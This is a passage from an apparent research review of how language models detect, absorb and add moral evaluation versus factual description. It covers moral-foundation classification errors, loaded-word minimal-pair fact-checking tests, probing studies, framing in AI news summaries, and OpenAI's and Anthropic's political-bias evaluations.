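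The models did much worse at finding particular foundations. With the simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 32% of the Reddit comments labelled "care" and 70% of those labelled "sanctity". GPT-4o mini missed about 90% for both "loyalty" and "sanctity". This can happen alongside many false alarms, because a model may correctly classify a comment as moral but give the wrong foundation or too few of them. The labels also made misses more likely, since a foundation counted as present if at least one annotator had marked it. If three annotators each marked a different foundation, a model had to give all three to avoid a miss.

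### Newer models

Tests of 2026 models mostly cover related skills. Kilov and colleagues asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 invented cases, then added irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. The additions often changed how many features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This is encouraging for cases that raise a moral issue, but all the cases did, so the test can't show how often a model would find a moral issue where there is none. *Less Is Moral* (2026) still used GPT-4o mini as a comparison for its new detector of moral foundations. The strongest current models may do better than the ones in the Moral Gap study, but these tests don't show by how much.

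### What over-flagging means in use

Suppose an editor uses Claude Sonnet 4 to check 1,000 comments, 100 of which have moral content. At the error rates for the second prompt, it would flag about 93 of those and 563, or nearly two thirds, of the 900 descriptive comments. Only one flag in seven would be right. Of the 344 comments that passed, only about 7 would have moral content, so the editor could mostly trust a pass.

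Certifying a longer text is harder, because every part has to pass. If errors on each paragraph were independent, the simple prompt, with its false alarm rate of 37%, would pass an article of ten purely descriptive paragraphs about 1% of the time, and DeBERTa would pass it about 8% of the time. Errors within one article are probably related, which would raise these pass rates, but a system with such error rates still couldn't reliably certify an article as purely descriptive.

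Detecting human values in single sentences from news articles and political manifestos is difficult even for trained classifiers. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, fine-tuned a classifier to detect whether a sentence expresses any of 19 values, such as security or tolerance. Its F1 score for identifying such sentences was about 0.73. About half of the sentences expressed a value, so answering "yes" every time would have scored about 0.67.

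### How far can contested labels excuse the models?

In some of the cases where the models and the labels disagree, the labels may be wrong. The Reddit annotators had a category called "thin morality" for moral judgements that fit no foundation, and Skórski and Landowska counted those comments as having no moral content. A comment that just says "that was wrong" could therefore count as non-moral, although it is clearly a moral evaluation. Some of Claude Sonnet 4's false alarms may be comments like this.

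The Moralization Corpus may have a similar problem. Its published scores are consistent with a test set in which about 31% of passages are moralising, but the final test data has about 45%. Becker and colleagues may have calculated the scores before adding the 278 passages that experts found on rechecking. If so, some of the models' "errors" were judgements that the experts later agreed with.

A month after their Moral Gap study, Skorski and Landowska published *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025). They estimated how reliable each annotator was and used this to calculate the most probable label for each text, instead of counting a foundation as present whenever one annotator marked it, as they had before. Against these new labels, three models missed an average of 19.4% of the texts expressing a given foundation, while the human annotators missed 52.7%. The models had more false alarms, at 16.1%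 compared with 10.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 8% of the "sanctity" comments on Reddit, down from 70% in the earlier study. Most of that change probably comes from the labels, though the prompts may also have differed.

They also give examples in which a model found moral content but no annotator did. One commenter asked whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator" and added that France "did little to support the uprisings". The second remark implies that France should have done more, much as "only 35 beds" implies that the city should have. An expert who reviewed a selection of such cases agreed with the models in most of them, though this doesn't show how often the models are right overall.

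The new labels helped the models much less in judging whether a comment has any moral content, which is the judgement needed to certify a text as descriptive. On Reddit, the average person had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on moral and non-moral comments) of 75%. Claude Sonnet 4 had 74%, DeepSeek-V3 68% and Llama 4 Maverick 62%. Contested labels can explain many of the missed foundations, but that doesn't show that these models can be trusted to certify a text.

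Some of the disagreement between people is also too consistent to be the result of carelessness. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, studied tweets labelled by 23 annotators, some of whom marked moral content much more readily than others. An ordinary fine-tuned BERT predicted individual annotators' labels with a macro F1 of 0.626. Adjusting for each annotator's general leanings raised this to 0.668, and modelling how each annotator responded to the text raised it to 0.728.

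A program built this way could report that, say, 9 of 23 annotators would probably see a moral judgement in a sentence, instead of giving a single yes or no. That would be more informative for implied verdicts, on which careful readers often differ. However, when Ren and colleagues averaged the most detailed model's predictions for all 23 annotators, the result matched the combined human labels less well than ordinary BERT's predictions did. They suggest this is because the model had to guess how annotators would label kinds of tweets that those annotators had never seen.

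## Do models keep fact and evaluation apart when they read?

A model that correctly labels "tore down" as loaded may still answer differently about what the police did when a report uses that phrase. Labelling tests can't detect this because their questions are about the wording, not the event. A more direct test is to give a model the same factual claim in plain and in loaded words, and ask each time whether the claim is true.

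### One word changed in a German claim

In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) ran this test with 930 German minimal pairs. They gathered 126 euphemisms and harsh terms from published lists, had GPT-4o mini suggest 450 more word pairs, and searched newspapers, tweets and fact-checked statements for claims containing one of the words. Then they swapped that word for its partner, which was sometimes softer, such as "pause in growth" for "recession", and sometimes harsher, such as "pension robbery" for "pension cut".

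One pair replaces "Obdachlose" (homeless people) with "Penner" (bums). In an invented example, "the city counted 900 homeless people in January" would become "the city counted 900 bums in January". Both sentences report the same count, so they should get the same verdict.

Two annotators discarded swaps that changed the facts, which left about a quarter of the candidates. Five annotators then marked whether each new word contained a judgement, and whether its users tend to be further left or right than users of the old word. Six models judged every claim three times and could answer only "True" or "False". A second prompt included the instruction to evaluate "objectively and independently of opinions or political interpretation".

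The table shows how each kind of swap multiplied the odds of a "True" verdict, which are the chance of "True" divided by the chance of "False". A factor of 1 means no effect. The factors are converted from the study's published coefficients, which adjust for the model's verdict on the original claim. The judgement columns compare judgemental new words with other new words, so they exclude any general effect of rewording.

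| Model | Judgemental word, plain prompt | Judgemental word, objective prompt | More right-wing word, plain prompt | More right-wing word, objective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| o4-mini | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.24 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
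| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | – | 0.76 | – |

If a model had an even chance of calling a claim true, adding a judgemental word would cut that chance to about 35% for Llama 4 Maverick, 30% for GPT-4o mini and 11% for o4-mini with the plain prompt. The effect was statistically significant for every model with both prompts. Across the whole dataset, political leaning had a significant effect only for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick with the plain prompt, and both favoured left-leaning wording. o4-mini also favoured left-leaning wording on social topics, but right-leaning wording on economic topics.

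Asking for objectivity weakened the effect of judgemental words in three models and strengthened it in two. Llama 3.3 went from favouring left-leaning wording overall to favouring right-leaning wording on economic topics. Llama 4 Maverick failed to give a valid answer to 92% of the prompts that asked for objectivity, so the table has no figures for it on those prompts. Jakob and colleagues suggest that these refusals may reflect caution, since its replies mentioned a lack of context.

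The finding that judgement matters more than politics is less secure than it appears in the table. The annotators agreed moderately on whether a new word was judgemental (Krippendorff's alpha 0.50) but poorly on its political direction (0.22). Random labelling errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so the table may understate the effect of politics.

Some of the pairs also differ in more than tone. The annotation rules treated "government" and "puppet government" as factually equivalent, but a puppet government is one that somebody else controls. A model that accepts "the government raised taxes" and rejects "the puppet government raised taxes" may be right both times. The word list also pairs "lobbying" with "bribery politics", which could be an allegation of a crime. The models could give only two answers, so they could not confirm that taxes went up and also reject the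 label. The "bums" pair doesn't have this problem, and a separate result for such pairs would be more convincing than the overall average.

### Is it a mistake to distrust loaded words?

Jakob and colleagues suggest that judgemental words lower the verdicts because emotionally loaded language is less common in reliable texts. If so, a loaded word is evidence about the source's reliability, and a careful reader with no other information should take it into account.

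Suppose half of the claims that reach a fact-checker are true, and that insulting words appear in 2% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. Among 1,000 claims, 10 true ones and 25 false ones would contain an insult, so the chance that a claim is true would fall from 50% to 29% if it contained one. The table implies about the same drop for GPT-4o mini, which would be rational under these assumptions. The rates are invented, but it is plausible that insults are more common in false claims. In PolBiX, nearly all of the true claims came from respected newspapers, while the false ones came from tweets and fact-checked statements.

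Minimal pairs only partly answer this defence. They show that the word caused the change in the verdict, because nothing else differed. The researchers added the word, so within the experiment it is not evidence about whether the claim is true. But the model is given only one version of the claim, and nothing in it shows that the word was added. Trusting the claim less because of the word could be a mistake in the experiment and still be reasonable with ordinary text.

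A stricter test would give the model a document that settles the matter, such as the city's own count of homeless people. The writer's reliability should then make no difference, so it would be an error if the model's verdict still changed when the writer used the word "bums". Telling the model that someone had changed the wording at random would also remove any reason to treat the word as evidence of the writer's reliability.

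Suspicion of angry language, even when rational, can harm people who are telling the truth. A resident who writes that "the thugs from city hall threw out my tent" may be reporting exactly what happened. A fact-checking tool that marks down angry language will more often disbelieve people who have something to be angry about.

For other purposes, users want models to be sensitive to wording. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) measures the slant of a news text by how far it shifts a model's probability estimates. The method requires models that faithfully reflect what a text implies, which is close to the opposite of what a fact-checker needs.

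People also draw sensible inferences from wording, as Flusberg and colleagues argued. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that some framing effects depend on people's ability to infer an implicit message from a sentence's form.

### From "claimed" to "remember that"

Research on this question began with models that only continued a text. Patel and Pavlick (2021), in *Was it "stated" or was it "claimed"?*, gave GPT-2 and other models prompts that differed in subtle signs of the author's opinion, such as "claimed" instead of "said". On average, prompts with these signs led to more polarised text that was more often about controversial people and events. This needn't be an error, since a writer who chooses "claimed" is probably more likely to go on to describe a dispute.

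Flusberg and Holmes (2024), in *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models*, gave newer models some of the materials that psychologists had used to test framing in people. The models showed some of the human effects but not others. Their one-page conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it supports little more than a warning against assuming that models respond to wording as people do.

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a falsehood such as "the capital of France is London", and expressed the falsehood in 19 ways. Each model then answered two questions, whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. It counted as accepting the falsehood only if it answered no to Paris and yes to London. To test only facts the models already knew, the researchers dropped any fact that a model got wrong without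 the misleading sentence.

Averaged over 16 open models, falsehoods were unusually persuasive in these forms:

- commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France")
- formal language
- the tone of an adult talking to a small child
- appeals to an authority
- emotional outbursts
- suppositions ("Suppose London is the capital of France")

Falsehoods were less persuasive when they were phrased as questions or counterfactuals, hedged with "might", or presented as somebody else's belief ("My brother believes..."). Larger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer falsehoods than smaller ones, but size made little difference among the instruction-tuned Qwen models. Accepting a falsehood is not always a mistake. Someone who begins with "suppose" is asking the model to pretend, and "yes" may be the right answer within the pretence.

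Emotional outbursts such as "just accept the goddamn truth" pressure the listener to agree, while judgemental words such as "bums" insult the people the claim is about. This difference may explain why the result for outbursts seems to conflict with PolBiX, where judgemental words made claims less believable. None of the 19 forms was designed to add a moral judgement of the claim's subject, so the experiment shows that wording can override known facts, but not that moral wording does.

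Similar problems appear when models answer professional questions. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics. It kept the facts of each question fixed and changed the wording to suggest different assumptions. Models that scored well on each version of a question did not necessarily give consistent answers across the versions.

Newer commercial models can also be sensitive to wording when people are not. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), models played survey participants whose starting opinions came from real people. Some simulated participants saw a statement that everyone should receive a basic income, and others saw the opposite. Gemini 3 Flash's simulated participants lowered their support by 0.54 points on average after the favourable statement and by 0.05 after the unfavourable one.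 For Claude Opus 4.6, the drops were 0.50 and 0.13. The wording had no significant effect on how real participants changed their minds. The test measured role-played opinions, so it is only indirect evidence about factual judgement.

### Bad outcomes and bad smells

The moral character of an event can also affect a factual judgement when the wording is neutral. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is beneficial, which is called the Knobe effect. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested small models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on 80 scenarios. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally.

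Before fine-tuning, the three models rated harmful and beneficial side effects as similarly intentional. After fine-tuning, all three rated the harmful ones as more intentional. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that models learn the bias during fine-tuning. That is plausible, but models without fine-tuning often follow instructions poorly, and a model that hadn't understood the question would also rate both kinds of side effect similarly.

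It is also unclear whether the fine-tuned models made a mistake. If competent speakers use "intentionally" partly to assign blame, even though it looks like a descriptive word, the models may have learned what it means. The philosophical dispute over "cruel" could also apply to "intentionally".

Influence also runs in the other direction, from irrelevant facts to moral verdicts. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before moral questions they had no bearing on. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell.

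In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's average probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30 percentage points compared with no story. Compared with a neutral story, the largest drop for any model was a little over 10 points. Much of the first drop therefore came from adding irrelevant text, whether or not it was unpleasant.

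The stories also affected judgements of other people. Qwen3 4B's probability of calling everyday actions wrong was more than 15 points higher than after a neutral story. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant change on either benchmark about other people's behaviour, though unpleasant stories did affect its own choices in clear-cut cases. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not consistently help, and it made the effect larger in Gemma and Llama. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

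A user who wants a verdict on the park clearance would therefore do well to leave out the story of a bad morning. Telling the model to ignore the story is a poor substitute, at least with small models.

### How a linear probe works

Answers alone can't show whether a model represents facts and evaluations separately and then mixes them, or never separates them at all. To investigate this, researchers examine activations, the numbers a model computes at each of its layers as it processes a text. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers. To build one for moral content, a researcher takes these steps:

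1. Run sentences labelled "moral" or "neutral" through the model and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train the probe to multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, so that moral sentences get high totals and neutral ones get low totals.
3. Test the probe on sentences it has not seen.

The model itself doesn't change. The probe's weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving activations in that direction raises the probe's total. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

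Probes can detect something like subjectivity. Yavuz, Kabir and Özkan (2025), in *Geopolitical Parallax*, trained probes on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a whole article. The probe built on the best Western model reached an F1 of 0.785 at predicting whether people had rated a news article as subjective. On computer-written articles about Palestine, probes built on Western models gave an average probability of "subjective" about 11 points higher than those built on Chinese models. A probe's result therefore depends on the underlying model as well as the text.

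### Moral directions

Two 2026 studies searched models' internal activations for the moral foundations, such as care and fairness. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, they subtracted a model's average activations on one set of scenarios from its average on another, then tested whether the resulting direction separated Reddit posts that people had labelled. It did for all five foundations in all seven models that had not been fine-tuned, which suggests that models learn these distinctions just from predicting text. However, the separation was sometimes weak. The threshold for success was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

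Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations on three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The six probe directions were clearly distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. This suggests that the foundations share a component, though Reblitz-Richardson notes that it might represent emotional weight rather than morality. Each probe had about 2,000 weights but was trained on only 64 sentences.

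These sentences contrast moral topics with neutral ones, rather than evaluation with description. One of Reblitz-Richardson's examples, from a related experiment on dilemmas, describes a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The sentence raises a moral question but doesn't say whether the nurse was right. A probe that separates it from a neutral sentence has detected a morally important situation, and a purely descriptive report can contain one.

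### What probes cannot show

A probe can extract information from a model's activations even if the model never uses it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a study of probes that separate true statements from false ones, acknowledges this limit and adds that such probes may not measure truth at all. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that these probes work mainly for recalled facts, and that those on early layers seem to pick up superficial features of sentences. A probe might also detect whether the model would judge an answer correct, which usually matches whether it is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) proposes separating the two by comparing correct answers the model would reject with wrong answers it would accept.

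Changing a model's activations gives better evidence that the model uses what they encode. When Yu and colleagues pushed activations along the direction for a moral foundation, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted as predicted in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Raimondi and colleagues removed the Knobe effect by replacing a fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those from the version before fine-tuning. That replacement also discards what the fine-tuned model computed in earlier layers, so it doesn't prove that the bias arises in that layer.

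Neither intervention shows that a model stores factual and evaluative content separately. A direction that changes moral answers might also change factual ones, and the researchers would have to test for that.

### The closest tests of separation

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found two almost unrelated directions in a model's activations. One tracked whether a moral question was about rules or consequences, and the other tracked whether the verdict was to permit or prohibit. So a model can represent a verdict separately from a style of moral reasoning, but both are part of moral evaluation rather than factual description.

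Liga and colleagues came closer by including descriptive sentences. Attention heads are the components that pass information between words, and the study located those that contributed most to the models' responses to moral content. These heads contributed somewhat less for descriptions of things, but as much for descriptions of people as for sentences that judge conduct (ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.09). The heads may therefore respond to sentences about people in general. Language models checked the labels for these descriptions and were more lenient than the human annotators. The result counts against a dedicated moral component, but one head can carry several kinds of information, so facts and evaluations could still be separable within it.

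*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) tests whether models separate fact from evaluation by examining their answers rather than their activations. It asks about the same candidates twice, once who is likely to be selected and once who should be. If a model predicts equal outcomes only because they would be fair, it has answered the second question instead of the first. Asking only who should be selected would not reveal this mistake, because equal outcomes might be the right answer to that question.

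No published study appears to have tested directly whether models store factual and evaluative content separately. Such a test would need a true and a false version of each sentence, each written in both plain and loaded words. If the model stores the two separately, a probe for truth should be unaffected by loaded wording, and a probe for evaluation should be unaffected by whether the sentence is true. Changing the activations along the direction one probe finds should also leave the model's answers about the other property unchanged. Researchers could build the sentences from words like "bums", which have plain equivalents, but thick terms like "cruel" would be harder to use because they don't have clear ones.

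## How much evaluation do models add to what they write?

To measure how much evaluation a model adds to its writing, researchers need something to compare the text with. Some have compared models' news summaries with human-written summaries, and others have compared them with the original articles. OpenAI and Anthropic use an LLM grader, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria.

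The result depends on whether AI summaries are compared with human summaries or with the original articles. Models from 2024 and earlier often framed the news more than human summarisers did. The AI summaries in 2026 web browsers removed slant from articles much more often than they added it.

### Compared with a human summary

Pastorino and Moosavi built a benchmark called Frame In, Frame Out (FIFO) by having a jury of three models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) label summaries as framed or not framed. It contains 15,499 of 27 systems' summaries of BBC articles, and each article also has a one-sentence summary written by a person. They checked the jury's labels against 320 expert labels (kappa 0.616). These came from one specialist in framing analysis, who settled doubtful cases with a second.

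The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the jury called framed and in 16.3% of the rest. To correct for the jury's errors, the benchmark therefore counts a summary as 0.778 if the jury calls it framed and as 0.163 if not. If the jury calls 60 out of 100 summaries framed, the calibrated rate is (60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163) / 100, or 53.2%.

That is about the rate for human summaries of political news, the most heavily framed of six topics. The human rate was lowest for health and science, at 31%. The more capable models included GPT-4, Claude and Llama. Nearly all models in this group exceeded the human rate on political news, and many also did on health and science. Smaller models such as BART often scored below the human rate, but their summaries were often poor, and a sentence may be too garbled to frame anything.

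Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because larger models in the same family framed slightly less. Training seems to matter more. Models fine-tuned on the dataset's plain human summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions (95% confidence interval).

### What the correction assumes

The two weights are the same for every system, which is appropriate only if the jury's labels are equally reliable for all of them. The human rates of 53% and 31% also rely on these weights, although the expert sample contained only summaries written by models. If the jury identifies framing more readily in a chatbot's prose than in a journalist's, the comparison with people is biased against the models.

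The assumption would fail even if the jury had the same error rates on all prose, because the share of its "framed" labels that are correct depends on how many of the summaries are framed. Suppose the jury catches 83% of framed summaries and wrongly flags 21% of unframed ones. Those rates would fit the published figures if the jury flagged about half of the expert sample. The table shows how the correction would then affect three imaginary systems.

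| Summaries really framed | Jury calls framed | Calibrated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 37% |
| 50% | 52% | 48% |
| 80% | 71% | 60% |

The correction moves every system's score towards the middle, so the ranking would stay the same but the real differences would be larger than the published ones. If the jury judged some systems' prose more harshly than others', the ranking could also be wrong.

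FIFO also can't show whether a model added the framing or copied it. If the BBC article described a "growing scandal", a faithful summary might repeat the phrase. The label also covers emphasis and claims about causes, so a framing rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the summaries made a moral judgement. All the summaries come from collections published in 2024, so they predate every current model.

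### Compared with the source

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) compared summaries with their source texts. The sources were 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini classified each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and a summary counted as changing the framing if its label differed from the source's. "Framing" here means emotional tone, which is different from selective emphasis and moral evaluation.

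Three of the four models changed the tone in 14.5% to 16% of the review summaries, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5%. For the interviews, the rates for all four models were between 21.9% and 26.2%. These totals combine changes in opposite directions. The table lists each direction separately, using sums of the published figures for each kind of change.

| Model | Reviews: neutral text gained a tone | Reviews: text became neutral | Interviews: neutral text gained a tone | Interviews: text became neutral |
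|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.1% | 11.3% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9% | 9.5% | 10.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.4% | 28.1% | 9.9% | 15.5% |

The few remaining changes turned positive texts negative or the reverse. Phi-3-mini's 34.5% comes mostly from customers' praise that it made neutral, so it is poor evidence that models add evaluation. The interviews are better evidence, because models added a tone there almost as often as they removed one, and the tone they added was usually negative.

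Some of the changes may be classifier errors. In one published example, a customer praises a tablet, lists its faults, and ends by calling it a disappointment and saying they are returning it. GPT-4o-mini classified this review as neutral and GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it as negative. A reader could reasonably think the summary was fair and the review's label was wrong. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and at least three of them are small.

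### Browser summaries in 2026

The best evidence on recent products comes from Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. In February and March 2026, they opened 13,777 political articles from 15 US news outlets in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet, and summarized them with each browser's built-in feature. They used GPT-5.2 to rate the articles and the 41,331 summaries for political slant, anger and fear. They used smaller classifiers to rate negativity and whether the text had a personal tone, putting the author's opinions or human-interest material ahead of the facts.

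| Quality | Reduced, where the article had it | Introduced, where the article did not |
|---|---|---|
| Political slant | 31% | 5% |
| Negativity | 35% | 9% |
| Anger | 56% | 2% |
| Fear | 21% | 12% |
| Personal tone | 73% | 2% |

The 5% figure for slant follows from the finding that 94.7% of neutral articles received neutral summaries. The paper's overview gives 2.6%, which appears to be the average of the separate rates for left-leaning and right-leaning slant.

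Some of these changes must be labelling errors. When people checked 25 articles and their 75 summaries, the automatic ratings were right 80% of the time for slant and 74% for fear. But if GPT-5.2 made the same random errors on articles and summaries, those errors would move about as many texts from slanted to neutral as from neutral to slanted. In fact, out of every 1,000 articles, about 392 were slanted and 120 of those received a less slanted summary, while only about 32 of the 608 neutral articles received a slanted one. Part of the difference could still come from length, since slant is harder to notice in a short text.

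The browsers toned down some kinds of article more often than others. Edge reduced slant in 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, whereas Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. All three were more likely to neutralise articles that favoured Republicans (41% on average) than articles hostile to them (23%). Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may have expressed favour and hostility differently. For example, if the praise was mostly in adjectives and the hostility mostly in reports of misconduct, an accurate summary would lose more of the praise. Whatever the cause, a tool that removed evaluation from only one side's articles could slant a reader's news even if it added no loaded words.

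None of the ratings counted missing facts, so a summary could be rated neutral even if it left out the freezing temperature and the number of residents, as the complaints report on the park did.

These results are compatible with FIFO, because a summary can be plainer than its source article and still contain more framing than the single sentence a BBC journalist would have written. The browser products are also newer, and many of the US articles were already slanted, so there was more slant to remove.

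### Essays that lose their opinions

Removing evaluation is a fault when the writer wanted it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a user study in which people wrote essays on a question with or without a model's help. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among those who wrote without it. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had taken no side, about 51% of the heavily aided ones would have. The statistical test involved only about 70 people, and a language model classified which side each essay took.

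The same paper found a different problem when models edited existing essays about self-driving cars. The edits moved essays with varied views towards supporting the cars. So a model may weaken opinions in one task and add them in another, and an average over many tasks could hide both.

### OpenAI's five axes of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested how ChatGPT's models answer questions. The test has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five versions each: liberal charged, liberal neutral, neutral, conservative neutral and conservative charged. The liberal charged prompt on immigration refers to "racist border militarization", and the conservative charged one describes the country as "being invaded".

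GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded each response on five axes and gave it an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). The table illustrates the axes with invented replies to the question "Why did the heartless city throw those people out into the cold?"

| Axis | Invented reply | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | "Your so-called 'heartless' city had its reasons." | Dismissive wording about the user's view |
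| User escalation | "Yes, it was a vicious attack on the poor." | Loaded wording that amplifies the user's |
| Personal political expression | "I think the clearance was wrong." | Open evaluative claims |
| Asymmetric coverage | A reply that gives the temperature but not the complaints | Selective emphasis |
| Political refusals | "I can't discuss that." | Willingness to answer |

Escalation and personal expression come closest to measuring evaluation in wording. Invalidation also concerns wording, but it is about the user's opinion rather than the event. A reply can have asymmetric coverage without any loaded words. Refusals don't measure evaluation, so a model could improve its overall score by answering more questions, even if its writing became no more neutral.

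OpenAI reports "worst-case scores" of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, both older models, and says the GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. When bias appeared, it was mostly personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on charged ones.

Charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. The models may be more easily drawn into liberal rhetoric, or the liberal prompts may have been more provocative, since writing one charged prompt for each side doesn't make the two equally strong.

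The scores are better for comparing models than for judging how biased any one model is. OpenAI's post doesn't explain what "worst-case" means, and if the figures are averages over many answers, a score of 0.1 could come from slight bias in most of them or severe bias in a few. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate its own standard of objectivity, did not score zero.

OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. Most of the responses in that traffic had nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, a rate of 0.01% would mean bias in one political response out of ten. OpenAI acknowledges that the low figure partly reflects how rare politically slanted questions are, but does not say how rare.

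### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether models treat opposing sides alike. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 US political topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposite sides, such as an essay in favour of a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labels the two responses as similarly helpful or one as better, and the even-handedness score is the share of pairs labelled similarly helpful.

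Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because the Claude models ran with their usual system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model), which asks for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. But Gemini scored highest without one, so the missing prompt may not explain GPT-5's lower score.

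This test measures symmetry between two answers rather than how much evaluation they contain. Suppose a user asks for one essay condemning the park clearance and another defending it. If the first calls the police thugs, the second calls the residents parasites, and both are equally well argued, the pair can get full marks. Two essays without such language would get the same score. OpenAI's test doesn't need a matching answer from the other side, so it could penalise a single loaded answer.

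Anthropic also measures how often models refuse and how often their responses acknowledge opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. The opposing-views measure doesn't count evaluation either. For example, the sentence "The clearance was cruel, although neighbours had complained" acknowledges the other side and still condemns the city.

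Newer models score close to the maximum for even-handedness. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% with no system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and for attempts to persuade the user. Users who make these requests want one-sided text, so the gain is weak evidence of whether the model adds judgements to a factual answer.

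These figures come from companies with a commercial interest in low bias. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* notes that a US executive order of July 2025 aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government use. Anthropic's results don't look tailored to favor Claude, though, since two competitors scored slightly better. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test.

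### Moralising outside politics

Chatbots have a reputation for moralising to people who only wanted information, but good counts of how often they do this are hard to find. Most of the available studies measure something else.

*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) asked four models to judge everyday situations, such as a father's reaction in a family dispute. None refused, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict in most of its answers, about 65%. GPT-4.1 Mini and two Llama models more often offered perspectives and advice without saying who was right. The users had asked for a judgement, so these results don't show how often models judge unasked. They do suggest that three of the four tend to avoid explicit verdicts even on request, though advice can still imply one.

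*Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) also found that model-written articles scored significantly lower than human-written ones on moral language, such as appeals to fairness and authority. But it covers only one topic, and people writing about COVID-19 may have been trying to change readers' behaviour as well as inform them.

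A model's answer can also contain evaluation when its wording is neutral. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* asks models who is likely to be selected and who should be, and scores how differently each model treats the two questions across 697 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 separated prediction from decision most clearly, with scores of 0.55 and 0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14 when it had to pick one candidate and 0.02 without that instruction. A recommendation presented as a prediction could mislead a user more than open moralizing, because nothing in the text reveals it.

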